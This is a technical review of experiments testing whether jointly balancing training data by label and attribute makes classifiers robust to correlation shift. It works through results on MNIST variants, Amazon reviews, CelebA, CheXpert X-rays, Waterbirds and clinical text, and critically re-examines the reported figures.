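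Joint balancing avoids this requirement because it uses a recorded attribute, so a single environment with overlap can suffice. It doesn't avoid the paper's computational hardness result. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which an exhaustive search finds the stable direction from a moderate number of examples, but no efficient algorithm can do so if a certain sparse-recovery problem is as hard as they assume. That assumption is unproved, and the result concerns worst cases.

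In this construction, the unstable information sits in one separate, visible feature. The hard part is finding the few other features that predict the label, and balancing the data or even deleting the unstable feature would leave that problem just as hard. The ideal predictor f* would exist and the sample would contain enough information to find it, but efficient training would still not get close enough to f* to satisfy the premise of Proposition 4.4.

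## Experiments in which the data-generating process is known

Researchers who build a dataset for an experiment choose its causal graph, so they can test the theory's prediction for that graph. For example, they can make a colour depend on the attribute alone, balance the data, train a network and check whether its errors differ between colours. The prediction can fail, for instance if the network still uses the colour after balancing has made it useless for predicting the label.

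Such experiments can't show how often real data meet the conditions for invariance, because the researchers chose whether their own data would meet them. Most of the attributes below are also simple and conspicuous, such as a block of colour or a fixed sentence, which makes them easier to separate from the core features than a patient's sex or age.

### Four tasks with different graphs

Schrouff and colleagues built three tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and one from Amazon reviews. In the MNIST tasks, a small network decides whether a digit is below five (Y = 0) or not (Y = 1). The label agrees with the digit 98% of the time.

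- Coloured noise: red noise (Z = 0) or blue noise (Z = 1) replaces the top of each image. In the correlated training data, 95% of images labelled 0 are red, compared with 10% of those labelled 1. The colour depends only on the attribute and the digit only on the label, so both conditions of Corollary 4.3 hold.
- Amazon reviews: BERT, a pretrained language model, predicts whether readers found a clothing review helpful. A hidden variable influences both the label and the attribute, and the attribute determines whether common words such as "the" end in "xxxx" or "yyyy". This is a causal task with a common cause, so the core features are not independent of Z given Y.
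- Second attribute: a green cross appears at the top left or top right of the coloured images, and its position is correlated with the label. The researchers balanced the colour but not the cross, so part of the input is still related to the label given Z.
- Entangled colour: the noise is red only if Y and Z are both 0, and blue otherwise. Y and Z are independent from the start, but the colour carries information about the label even when Z is known. This also breaks the condition on the non-core features.

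Each network was tested on data in which neither the attribute nor any added feature was related to the label. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Task | Training data | Accuracy on training distribution | Accuracy on uncorrelated test | Worst-cell accuracy | Equalized-odds gap | Recovery of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured noise | Correlated | 0.937 | 0.717 | 0.380 | 0.539 | 0.996 |
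| Coloured noise | Jointly balanced | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.836 | 0.018 | 0.486 |
| Amazon reviews | Class-balanced | 0.658 | 0.558 | 0.092 | 0.542 | 0.690 |
| Amazon reviews | Jointly balanced | 0.574 | 0.583 | 0.399 | 0.060 | 0.545 |
| Second attribute | Jointly balanced | 0.769 | 0.647 | 0.555 | 0.094 | 0.665 |
| Entangled colour | Jointly balanced | 0.903 | 0.672 | 0.000 | 0.554 | 0.881 |

The equalized-odds gap is the difference between the two groups' average predictions, averaged over the two labels. "Recovery of Z" is a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting the attribute from the network's penultimate layer, with chance at 0.5. The paper defines worst-group accuracy over attribute groups, but the reported values only make sense for label-attribute cells. If one attribute group, which is half of the test set, had an accuracy of 0.380, the other would need more than 100% to bring the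 average to 0.717.

The coloured-noise results agree with the theory. Colour alone predicts the label 92.5% of the time in the correlated data, and the ordinary network was only slightly more accurate. If its predictions are treated as yes-or-no, the figures imply that it was right on about 99% of test images where colour and label had their usual pairing, and on 45% of the others. After balancing, accuracy in the worst cell was 83.6%, though with a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points across runs.

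For yes-or-no predictions and evenly split labels, the equalized-odds gap equals the range of error rates across the whole correlation-shift family. Balancing therefore reduced that range from about 54 percentage points to about two. This reduction is better evidence of invariance than the similar accuracies of 0.871 and 0.880, because the balanced data and the uncorrelated test data have almost the same distribution.

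### What the other three tasks show

Joint balancing also brought the reviews classifier close to equalized odds, with a gap of 0.060. Its accuracy in the worst cell was still only 0.399. Given that gap, accuracy for the other group with the same label was at most about 0.52, so most of the shortfall comes from a difference between the labels, not the groups. Risk invariance allows differences between labels.

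Schrouff and colleagues take the drop from 0.658 to 0.574 as a sign that balancing may not be optimal for this causal task. The comparison is weak evidence because each figure comes from a different distribution. Accuracy also fell for coloured noise, from 0.937 to 0.871, although according to the theory the balanced classifier is the best risk-invariant one in that case. On the uncorrelated reviews, the jointly balanced model was slightly more accurate than the class-balanced one.

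The size of the failure with a second attribute is hard to interpret. The paper says that the cross's position is V = 0 in 20% of images labelled 0 and 90% of those labelled 1. If the position depended only on the label, balancing would make the cross and the colour independent, and a classifier that used only the cross would be 85% accurate. But the paper reports a correlation of −0.16 between them after balancing, and the network was only 77% accurate on its own training distribution. The data may have differed from this description, and the network was probably far from the lowest-risk classifier.

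The zero in the entangled task arose because every training image labelled 1 was blue, so a network could label every red image 0 without making a training error. In the test data, colour depended on Z alone, so half of the images labelled 1 were red, and the network got essentially all of them wrong.

The other figures fit this explanation. If the network predicted 0 for every red image, the two accuracies in the table imply that it was right on about 76% of blue images labelled 0 and 92% of blue images labelled 1. Its equalized-odds gap would then be 0.58, close to the reported 0.554.

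The test therefore changed P(X|Y,Z), which correlation shift keeps fixed. If only P(Z|Y) had changed, the same network's error rate would have ranged from about 4% to 16%. As the theory predicts, the network would still not be risk-invariant, but the failure would be much milder than one would expect from a worst-cell accuracy of zero. The test with a second attribute was also not a correlation shift, because it broke the link between the cross and the label.

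### Adding an independence penalty

Schrouff and colleagues then trained networks on the balanced MNIST data with a penalty on dependence between the prediction and Z given Y. They tried 14 penalty strengths, running each five times, and reported the results as curves.

With coloured noise, the penalty made little difference because balancing had already produced a classifier that met the condition.

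With entangled colour, medium penalty strengths markedly improved performance on the worst cell and brought accuracy on the balanced and uncorrelated data close together. This is because images labelled 0 are red or blue depending on Z, so a network that relies on colour gives them different scores and incurs the penalty. The easiest way to avoid the penalty is to ignore colour, which also helps with the red images labelled 1 that never appeared in training.

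With a second attribute, the penalty hurt performance. Accuracy levelled off on the balanced data but was low on the uncorrelated test, and the worst cell fell to chance. Schrouff and colleagues suggest that the network came to rely entirely on the cross, which would give 50% accuracy in every cell once the cross no longer followed the label. The graph alone does not explain this result, because the digit is also independent of the colour given the label, so even a perfect penalty would allow the network to use the digit.

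For the reviews, they used the marginal penalty, which suits a causal task with a common cause. They tested each model at several strengths of the link between the hidden variable and the attribute. On unbalanced training data, medium and high penalties made accuracy nearly constant across the tests. On jointly balanced data, medium penalties made it vary more. At the same penalty strength, models trained on balanced data were also less accurate across the test sets.

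This comparison is better evidence against balancing the reviews than the drop in training accuracy is, because all the models were evaluated on the same tests. It also supports the earlier argument that balancing and a marginal penalty work against each other in such tasks.

### Birds on land and water

Makar and colleagues compared weighting alone with weighting plus a penalty. They cut gulls and warblers out of photographs and placed them on water or land backgrounds, with the type of bird as the label and the background as the attribute. They fine-tuned a pretrained image network in 20 simulations, each with new data splits and new pairings of birds and backgrounds. The test sets differed in how often bird and background matched. The paper reports AUROC as curves, which show how the methods rank more clearly than how much they differ.

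In one version, bird and background were unrelated in training, so weighting was unnecessary. Every method kept roughly the same performance when the test correlation changed, as the theory predicts. Networks with a marginal penalty also did better than the others at every test correlation, which fits the finite-sample argument that a penalty can improve learning even when there is no correlation to remove. This advantage disappeared with the original background photographs, many of which were hard to recognize as land or water.

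In the other version, the background matched the bird 90% of the time in training. Weighting did best among the methods without a penalty. Adding a weighted marginal penalty improved on it, especially when the test correlation was far from the training one. Logistic loss and the Brier score (mean squared error of the probabilities) gave the same ranking. The best method still depended somewhat on the background.

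The penalty also needed the weights to work well. As the theory predicts, a strict marginal penalty on unweighted data gave a fairly stable classifier that performed poorly.

The conditional penalty is valid without weights, but it did worse than the weighted marginal penalty. This fits the earlier point that splitting each batch by label makes the conditional penalty's estimates noisier. With batches of 16 images, the conditional penalty was far less accurate than the weighted method, and its AUROC varied more between runs at every batch size.

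Makar and colleagues attribute the penalty's advantage over weighting alone to the high variance of weighted estimates. Another possible reason is that they trained for 200 passes through the data, and weights can lose their effect once a network fits every example. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The researchers also selected the final model differently for each method. For weighting alone, they chose the model with the best validation accuracy, while for their main method, they first rejected models that showed detectable dependence on the background.

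### Mixed measurements and coloured digits

Puli and colleagues tested NuRD, their method that combines balanced data with a constrained representation, on a two-class version of the earlier two-measurement example. The label Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Z is normally distributed with mean a when Y = 1 and −a when Y = 0. The input consists of a very noisy measurement of Y − Z and a precise measurement of Y + Z. They trained on 10,000 examples with a = 0.5 and tested on 2,000 with a = −0.9, using ten random seeds.

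They compare ordinary training with the full method. The table also shows what weighting alone would achieve, calculated from the stated distributions for the lowest-risk classifier on Q. The same kind of calculation for ordinary training gives 85% at a = 0.5 and 39% at a = −0.9, almost exactly the measured figures.

| Classifier | Training (a = 0.5) | Balanced (a = 0) | Test (a = −0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
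| Ordinary training | 84% | 72% (calculated) | 39% |
| Weighting alone (calculated) | 84% | 73% | 44% |
| NuRD with reweighting | 71% | 66% | 58% |
| Sum of the two measurements (calculated) | 63% | 63% | 63% |

Weighting alone barely changes the classifier, because the precise measurement mixes label and attribute and remains useful on balanced data. Most of the improvement on the test data therefore comes from the constraint on the representation. NuRD's accuracy was still 13 points lower on the test data than on the training data, so it had not fully learned to use only the sum.

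With a stronger constraint, the test accuracy rose to 61%, but only after Puli and colleagues left out runs with a large validation loss. Some runs with the stronger constraint did no better than guessing.

They also coloured images of the digits 0 and 1 so that the colour matched the label 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test. The digit matched the label 75% of the time, so a classifier that ignored colour could be at most 75% accurate.

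- Ordinary training was 90% accurate on the training distribution and 10% accurate on the test, exactly what following the colour would give.
- NuRD with reweighting was 75% accurate on both.
- NuRD with a generative model, which creates new balanced images, was 73% accurate on the training distribution and 68% on the test. On its own generated images it was 80% accurate, more than the digit allows, so those images probably contained some other clue to the label.

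Here the digit and the colour are separate features, and the conditions for balancing hold. Weighting alone should also reach 75% with enough data, so this result doesn't show that the constraint was needed.

In a third simulated task, Puli and colleagues classified images of birds on backgrounds, using the image border as Z instead of a recorded background type. The background matched the bird in 90% of training images and 10% of test images. Test accuracy was 66% with ordinary training and 83% with NuRD. Ordinary training on balanced data, in which bird and background were unrelated, reached 90%, so balanced data worked better here than correcting skewed data with a partial record of the background.

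An ordinary network trained on images with the border cropped out was still only 65% accurate, because the background is also visible in the center.

### Language models trained on balanced text

Matton and colleagues include a balanced-training reference in their study of counterfactual editing. They fine-tuned six language models, with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, on two tasks:

- Decide whether a solution to a maths problem is correct. The attribute is a sentence at the end, in which the user says that the solution is correct, that it is incorrect, or that they are unsure.
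- Decide whether a biography describes an attorney or a paralegal. The attribute is gender.

In the skewed training data, 95% of incorrect solutions and 5% of correct ones came with the opinion that the solution was incorrect. In the other task, 95% of attorneys and 5% of paralegals were men. The test data reversed these associations. In the balanced training data, each opinion or gender was equally common under both labels.

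The table gives AUROC on the reversed test, averaged over the six models. "All text" means that fine-tuning trained the model to predict the whole input as well as the label.

| Method | Maths, all text | Maths, label only | Occupation, all text | Occupation, label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.062 | 0.077 | 0.271 | 0.378 |
| Balanced fine-tuning | 0.688 | 0.791 | 0.938 | 0.945 |
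| Counterfactual editing | 0.725 | 0.676 | 0.930 | 0.945 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, models ranked correct and incorrect solutions almost in reverse order. Balancing corrected this in every setting. These figures cover only the reversed test, so they show that balanced models work under a large shift but not that their risk is constant.

To train the balanced models, Matton and colleagues could also fill the rare cells without the large weights that reweighting needs and without discarding many examples. They could attach any opinion to any solution, and they used a language model to change the gender in some biographies when they needed more examples.

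Editing did better than balancing in one of the four settings. In theory, no other invariant classifier should beat the best classifier for balanced data, so the models fine-tuned on balanced data must have fallen short of that best classifier, unless the difference is due to chance. Each model was trained only once per setting, so chance is hard to rule out.

### Agreement with the proofs and remaining doubts

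The experiments agree most clearly with the theory in tasks where the label and attribute affect separate parts of the input. In these tasks, networks trained on balanced data had nearly equal errors across groups, or kept working when the correlation reversed. The failures with mixed features and with a second attribute are also in the predicted direction, although two of the tests involved a wider shift than the proofs cover. For causal tasks, the penalty experiments support the claim that balancing changes the relation between the core features and the attribute, but they use only one semi-synthetic dataset.

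Most of the tests also check invariance at only a few correlations. In the bird experiments, as in the X-ray tests described earlier, the correlation changed for both labels together, so a classifier's errors on one label could offset its errors on the other.

The number of runs ranges from one per setting for the language models to 20 simulations for the birds, and some of the reported differences are small relative to the variation between runs. All the labels and most of the attributes are binary. Schrouff and colleagues mostly balanced their data by subsampling. They expect other methods to give similar results but note that reweighting can be noisier and may work less well in very large networks.

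## Tests on photographs, medical data and standard benchmarks

Researchers don't know the full causal graph behind a collection of celebrity portraits or hospital records. If a classifier trained on balanced data still treats two groups differently, they have to work out from the results which of several conditions may have failed.

### Blond hair in CelebA

Schrouff and colleagues trained networks to detect blond hair in the CelebA portraits, with perceived gender as the attribute Z. By the counts of Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. (Schrouff and colleagues give about half and 7%, without explaining the difference.)

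They trained a VGG network, a standard image classifier, in four ways: on the original data, on a balanced subset of 4,096 images, on that subset after pre-training on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and on the original data with a penalty on the dependence between the prediction and gender given hair colour. They tested every model on balanced data.

| Training | Accuracy | Worst-cell accuracy | Equalized-odds gap | Recovery of Z |
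|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.791 | 0.314 | 0.243 | 0.868 |
| Balanced | 0.839 | 0.674 | 0.125 | 0.709 |
| Pre-trained, then balanced | 0.874 | 0.726 | 0.111 | 0.740 |
| Original data with penalty | 0.813 | 0.146 | 0.001 | 0.630 |

As in the MNIST experiments, the "worst group" must be a combination of label and attribute. If 42% of the test images showed men, a model that was right for only 14.6% of the men, or only 14.6% of the women, could not reach an overall accuracy of 0.813.

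Balancing more than doubled the accuracy in the worst cell and halved the equalized-odds gap. To explain the remaining gap, Schrouff and colleagues assumed that the task is anti-causal, which left three possible causes: features that mix hair colour and gender, a network representation that mixes them, or a second attribute that had not been balanced.

They first pre-trained the network to improve its representation. Accuracy rose, but the equalized-odds gap barely changed, so they concluded that the representation was probably not the cause. Next they applied the penalty to the original data. They expected performance to level off if the cause was mixed features, as the network learned to use only the core features, and accuracy in the worst cell to collapse if the cause was a second attribute. Accuracy in the worst cell did collapse, so they suggest that a second attribute is the cause.

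The evidence for this diagnosis is weak at each step. Pre-training was meant to separate hair colour from gender in the representation, but gender was slightly easier to recover afterwards (0.740 against 0.709), so the experiment doesn't rule out a representation that mixes the two.

A simpler explanation for the penalty result is that the penalized model calls almost nobody blond. About 15% of the people in CelebA are blond, so a classifier that called nobody blond would have an accuracy of about 0.85, a worst-cell accuracy of zero and no equalized-odds gap. The penalized model's figures are close to these. Schrouff and colleagues note that a penalty can produce a trivial classifier when there is a second attribute, but a penalty that is too strong can do the same on any graph. The worst-cell accuracy also had a standard deviation of 0.172 across runs, larger than its mean.

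They also searched for the missing attribute directly, by correlating hair colour with CelebA's 39 other recorded attributes. The correlation that grew most after balancing was with black hair, which is itself a hair colour. They found no major pattern, and suggest that many small effects may combine or that CelebA doesn't record the missing attribute.

Other work on CelebA gives another reason for doubt. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues discarded images to equalize the cells, their pre-trained network reached 85.6% accuracy in the worst cell. A hidden attribute in the portraits would have affected both studies. But Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used a different network and tuning from Schrouff and colleagues, and equal cells make half of the training images blond, which helps in the blond cells. Schrouff and colleagues' test data can't have had equal cells, because with an accuracy of 0.146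 in the worst cell, overall accuracy could not then have exceeded 0.787. If their 400 test images kept CelebA's usual frequencies, only about 25 showed blond men. An accuracy of 70% on 25 images has a standard error of nine percentage points.

Low accuracy in the worst cell may therefore partly reflect how rare blond hair is, and risk invariance allows accuracy to differ between labels. The equalized-odds gap of 0.125 is better evidence that the balanced classifier still depended on gender. The cause could be a hidden attribute, or it could be mixed features, since short hair shows less colour than long hair. The task may not even be anti-causal, because although hair colour affects the photograph, annotators assigned the label after looking at it.

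### Pneumonia in CheXpert

Makar and D'Amour used real X-ray images in their experiment but chose the correlation themselves. After selecting patients, they had 21,232 studies and held out 30% for testing. They excluded other lung conditions because these can look like pneumonia, which made the task easier than diagnosis in a hospital.

They then created the skew described at the start and compared four ways of training a pre-trained network, testing each at six correlations:

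- Ordinary training had the highest AUROC at the training correlation, but its AUROC fell fastest as the correlation weakened or reversed.
- A conditional penalty reduced the dependence on sex without removing it.
- A marginal penalty on unweighted data overcorrected. The network still used sex, but in the opposite direction.
- A marginal penalty with joint-balancing weights gave the least dependence on sex. It did worse than ordinary training and the conditional penalty at the training correlation, and better at the correlations furthest from it.

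Makar and D'Amour report these results as curves, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences. They also measured the spread of each model's logistic loss across the six test sets. Ordinary training had the largest spread and the largest violation of equalized odds, and the weighted penalty did better than the conditional one on both measures. The unweighted marginal penalty came closer to demographic parity than the weighted one did, but its loss varied more across the test sets.

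This agrees with the theory for anti-causal tasks, including the prediction that equalized odds and stable risk occur together. The equalized-odds measure is useful here because errors on the two labels could offset each other in the six test sets.

In theory, the conditional penalty should have worked as well as the weighted one. Makar and D'Amour attribute its worse performance to noisier estimates. Their measurements support this, because the conditional penalty was less consistent between training and test data when the network had been trained with it.

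None of the four methods used weights alone, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from balancing and how much from the penalty. The number of networks trained, 30, equals the number of hyperparameter settings, so each setting probably had a single run. If so, the error bars, which come from resampling the test set, leave out the variation between runs.

### Simple balancing on four benchmarks

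Between 2021 and 2022, two studies made balancing a standard baseline. Both used CelebA and three other datasets:

- Waterbirds, in which researchers pasted birds onto land or water backgrounds. Its smallest cell has 56 of the 4,795 training images.
- MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs introduced earlier as MNLI. The attribute here is a negation word in the second sentence, which makes the label "contradiction" more likely.
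- CivilComments, in which the label is whether an online comment is toxic and the attribute is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared balancing with Group DRO, a method that keeps raising the weight of whichever label-attribute cell has the highest loss. They tried 50 hyperparameter settings for each method and dataset, running each setting five times. The table gives the percentage accuracy in the worst cell.

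| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Equal classes, weighted sampling | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Equal classes, discarding | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 |
| Equal cells, weighted sampling | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Equal cells, discarding | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

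Equalizing the cells improved on ordinary training on all four datasets, though by only one or two points on MultiNLI. It matched Group DRO on every dataset except MultiNLI. Discarding examples to equalize only the classes did worse than ordinary training on three of the four. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest this method can drop most of the examples in the rarest cells.

They attribute the MultiNLI result to negation words appearing in only a small part of the data. The problem is then mild, but fully balancing the data by discarding examples until the cells are equal leaves only 9,126 of 206,175 sentence pairs. Negation is also a necessary feature in the sense discussed earlier, so the aim can't be a classifier that ignores it.

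Much of the benefit depended on using attribute labels in the validation set to choose hyperparameters and decide when to stop training. Selecting models by average accuracy instead lowered the mean worst-cell accuracy over the four datasets from 73.5% to 57.9% for ordinary training and from 78.8% to 68.4% for discarding examples to equalize cell sizes. An investigator who balances the training data but ignores the attribute when selecting a model may therefore lose more worst-cell accuracy than balancing gained.

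### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, balanced only the data for the last layer. They trained a network in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer with one fitted to held-out data with cells of equal size. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the results.

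| Dataset | Worst cell, ordinary | Worst cell, retrained | Average, ordinary | Average, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The averages weight each cell by its frequency in the training data, where the correlation still holds, so they are expected to fall when the classifier stops using it. For Waterbirds, the worst-cell error rate of 7.1% also limits how much the overall error rate can vary, since it must stay between zero and 7.1% however the cell sizes change.

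The method works only if the network has already learned the core features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the backgrounds of the Waterbirds test images with plain grey. A network trained with no rare combinations correctly classified 38.4% of the worst cell with the original backgrounds and 94% with grey ones. It had learned to recognize the birds but gave too much weight to the background. In this situation, a simple last layer can remove the attribute, as the finite-sample theory requires.

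Schrouff and colleagues believe that this success depends on pre-training with large datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues report similar results without pre-training, in tests on images that pair an easy digit with a harder picture. The core features were difficult to recover only when the digit matched the label perfectly and the other picture was much harder, such as a car or a truck.

With ordinary training, worst-cell accuracy on CelebA was 79.7% in one study and 46.9% in the other, so balancing appeared to add about six points in the first and 41 in the second. Tuning and model selection can therefore matter more than the choice of balancing method, and gains from different papers are not comparable.

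### Bias that survives balancing

Other studies from the same period found that balancing was not enough. According to Schrouff and colleagues, *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, the 2019 study of image classifiers mentioned earlier, found that balancing did not reduce bias amplification. Bias amplification occurs when a model's predictions link a label and an attribute more strongly than its training data do.

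*CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2024) examines balancing for models that learn from images and text together. Schrouff and colleagues also say that it confirmed the earlier study's explanation, which was unrecorded attributes. Alloula and colleagues cite *CLIP the Bias* as evidence that rebalancing can make pre-trained models fairer. The two readings are compatible, since balancing may remove recorded associations and leave others in place.

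### When the mix of groups matters

Alloula and colleagues (December 2025) studied how a model's accuracy on one group depends on that group's share of the training data. They kept the total number of examples fixed and raised the share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. This is closer to group balancing than to joint balancing, since it changes P(Z) without targeting the correlation between Y and Z.

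The tests used coloured digits, chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. The results varied widely between attributes. The X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its training data included any. The skin model was almost ten percentage points less accurate on images from one source when its training data included none from that source. Neither a group's rarity, the model's initial accuracy on it, nor an uneven split of its labels reliably predicted which groups would benefit from more data.

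A better predictor was how far apart the groups lay in the model's internal representation W. For each label, Alloula and colleagues measured the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of W. If that distance is at most ε, and two classifiers use the same W, then

|change in accuracy on one group| ≤ 2ε + |change in overall accuracy|.

This holds for balanced accuracy, the measure plotted in the experiments, which is the average of the accuracies on the two labels. It holds for ordinary accuracy only if the test data also has equal base rates.

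The distance also matters for joint balancing. When ε is zero, W is independent of Z given Y, so every classifier built on W satisfies equalized odds. Retraining the last layer on jointly balanced data therefore can't make the classifier more invariant. In practice the distance is hard to estimate, and estimates from small samples tend to be too large.

Alloula and colleagues also fine-tuned two large radiology models. Balancing by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by imaging procedure or X-ray angle raised average group accuracy by two or three percentage points. The distances between representations had predicted this order. A model can do equally well under any mix of women and men and still rely on a strong link between sex and diagnosis, so the result doesn't show that sex information in an X-ray is harmless.

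### Text from several sources

In May 2026, Tan, Sheng and colleagues directly tested the effect of changing correlations in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*. Their attribute is the source of a text, such as the hospital that wrote a clinical note. In training, they made positive labels four times as common in one source as in the other, then reversed the ratio for the main test. Labels and sources were each evenly split, so the source alone predicted the training label correctly 80% of the time.

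They compared 18 training methods, trying 16 hyperparameter settings for each and then running the best setting five times. The table gives worst-group accuracy after the reversal for five of the methods.

| Training | Drug abuse | Mortality | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Duplicating rare examples | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Discarding common examples | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
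| Retraining the last layer | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Conditional adversarial penalty | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

Balancing the whole training set had the highest average of all the methods. Retraining only the last layer helped less, and it didn't help with predicting mortality. Tan and colleagues found the same advantage for balancing when the attribute was sex, race or genre instead of source. But even balanced models did worse than random guessing on the worst group when predicting mortality.

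Tan and colleagues also found that worst-group accuracy followed nearly a straight line as they varied the correlation in the test data, with R² between 0.86 and 0.97. The cell risks explain why. If a(y,z) is the accuracy within a cell, the accuracy on source z is

Σ_y P(y|z) a(y,z),

which is linear in that source's base rate. (This also suggests that their groups are the sources, because accuracy within a label-source cell would not change with the correlation.) Four cell accuracies are therefore enough to draw the whole curve. Tan and colleagues recommend such a stress test before deployment, since accuracy at the training correlation was a poor guide to accuracy after the shift.

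Other recent studies try to balance data without attribute labels. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (August 2026), a short report, describes a method that estimates which training examples break the usual pattern and gives them more weight. Worst-cell accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, although the method flagged about twice as many examples as it should have. The result comes from a single run on one dataset, and the 57.3% baseline is far below the 85.5% that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues got from ordinary training.

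In *SpurCon* (2026), a baseline that weights medical images by inferred group came second on CheXpert. On a collection of skin images, a baseline with higher average accuracy than the paper's own method misclassified every example in its worst group.

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, used ten benchmarks to study methods that select a small subset of the training data. Favouring difficult examples sometimes weakened the correlation between label and attribute, but it didn't reliably make the resulting models more robust. One likely reason is that selecting by difficulty also changes which examples appear within each cell, so the subset doesn't follow the balanced distribution Q.

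### Testing on the right population

Many evaluations split a dataset at random, so the test data have the same correlation as the training data. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* why such tests can't show a benefit from removing information about the attribute. If the attribute helps prediction in training, it helps equally in the test, so removing it discards useful information. If it doesn't help, an ideal classifier would ignore it anyway.

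The experiments covered five medical image datasets and 660 training runs. When the training and test data matched, removing the attribute left accuracy about the same or lower for every group. The researchers then altered the training data by changing how a disease looked in one group, how common it was or how accurately it was labelled, and tested on unaltered data. Removing the attribute helped only when the disease's appearance had been changed and the attribute was easy to detect in the image.

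The second change is the closest to a correlation between Y and Z, and removal helped little there. This fits the theory, because the main method made the representation independent of the attribute overall, which is the wrong independence for an anti-causal task with unequal base rates. These results are about removal, but the argument about matching test data also applies to balancing. Average accuracy on a random split measures what a balanced classifier loses if the correlation persists, but not what it gains if the correlation changes.

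Jones and colleagues add that a suitable natural test is hard to find. It requires biased training data and unbiased test data, and anyone with enough unbiased data could train on them instead. Researchers therefore add biases to real data, as Jones and colleagues did, but this assumes that the original data are unbiased.

### Checks with X, Y and Z in hand

An investigator with recorded attributes can begin by counting the examples in each cell. An empty cell rules out joint balancing, and a very small one, such as the 56-image cell in Waterbirds, limits both training and testing. The investigator can then check whether other recorded attributes still predict the label Y in the balanced data. Checking them one at a time can miss a combination that predicts Y, so it is better to train a model on all of them together, once with Z and once without.

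The most informative check is to measure the classifier's risk in each cell on held-out data. Together with P(Y), these risks determine the gap between the classifier's highest and lowest overall risk under correlation shift. This check requires neither a causal graph nor a series of artificial test sets. The main obstacle is sampling error in the rare cells, which the investigator should report along with the gap. The investigator must use other data to train the classifier and to choose its stopping point and hyperparameters.

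If the gap is large, a penalty can help narrow down the cause. Trying several penalty strengths and comparing each model with one that ignores the input is useful, because we learn little about the data from a model that has collapsed to a constant prediction. Replacing or masking part of the input, as with the grey backgrounds, can show whether the network has learned the core features.

These checks can't show why the label and attribute are correlated. As in the earlier review example, selection and a common cause can look the same in the recorded data, but balancing gives an invariant classifier only when the correlation comes from selection. The checks also can't rule out an unrecorded attribute, which may not affect the measured cell risks but may still cause errors when its own correlation with the label changes.

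We cannot tell from one hospital's data what will change at another. Resampling old X-rays doesn't change how the images look within each cell (a combination of diagnosis and sex), so a classifier can pass every such test and still fail on images from a different scanner. Testing for this requires X-rays from the new hospital, with each patient's diagnosis and sex recorded, and enough of them to estimate the classifier's risk in each cell.
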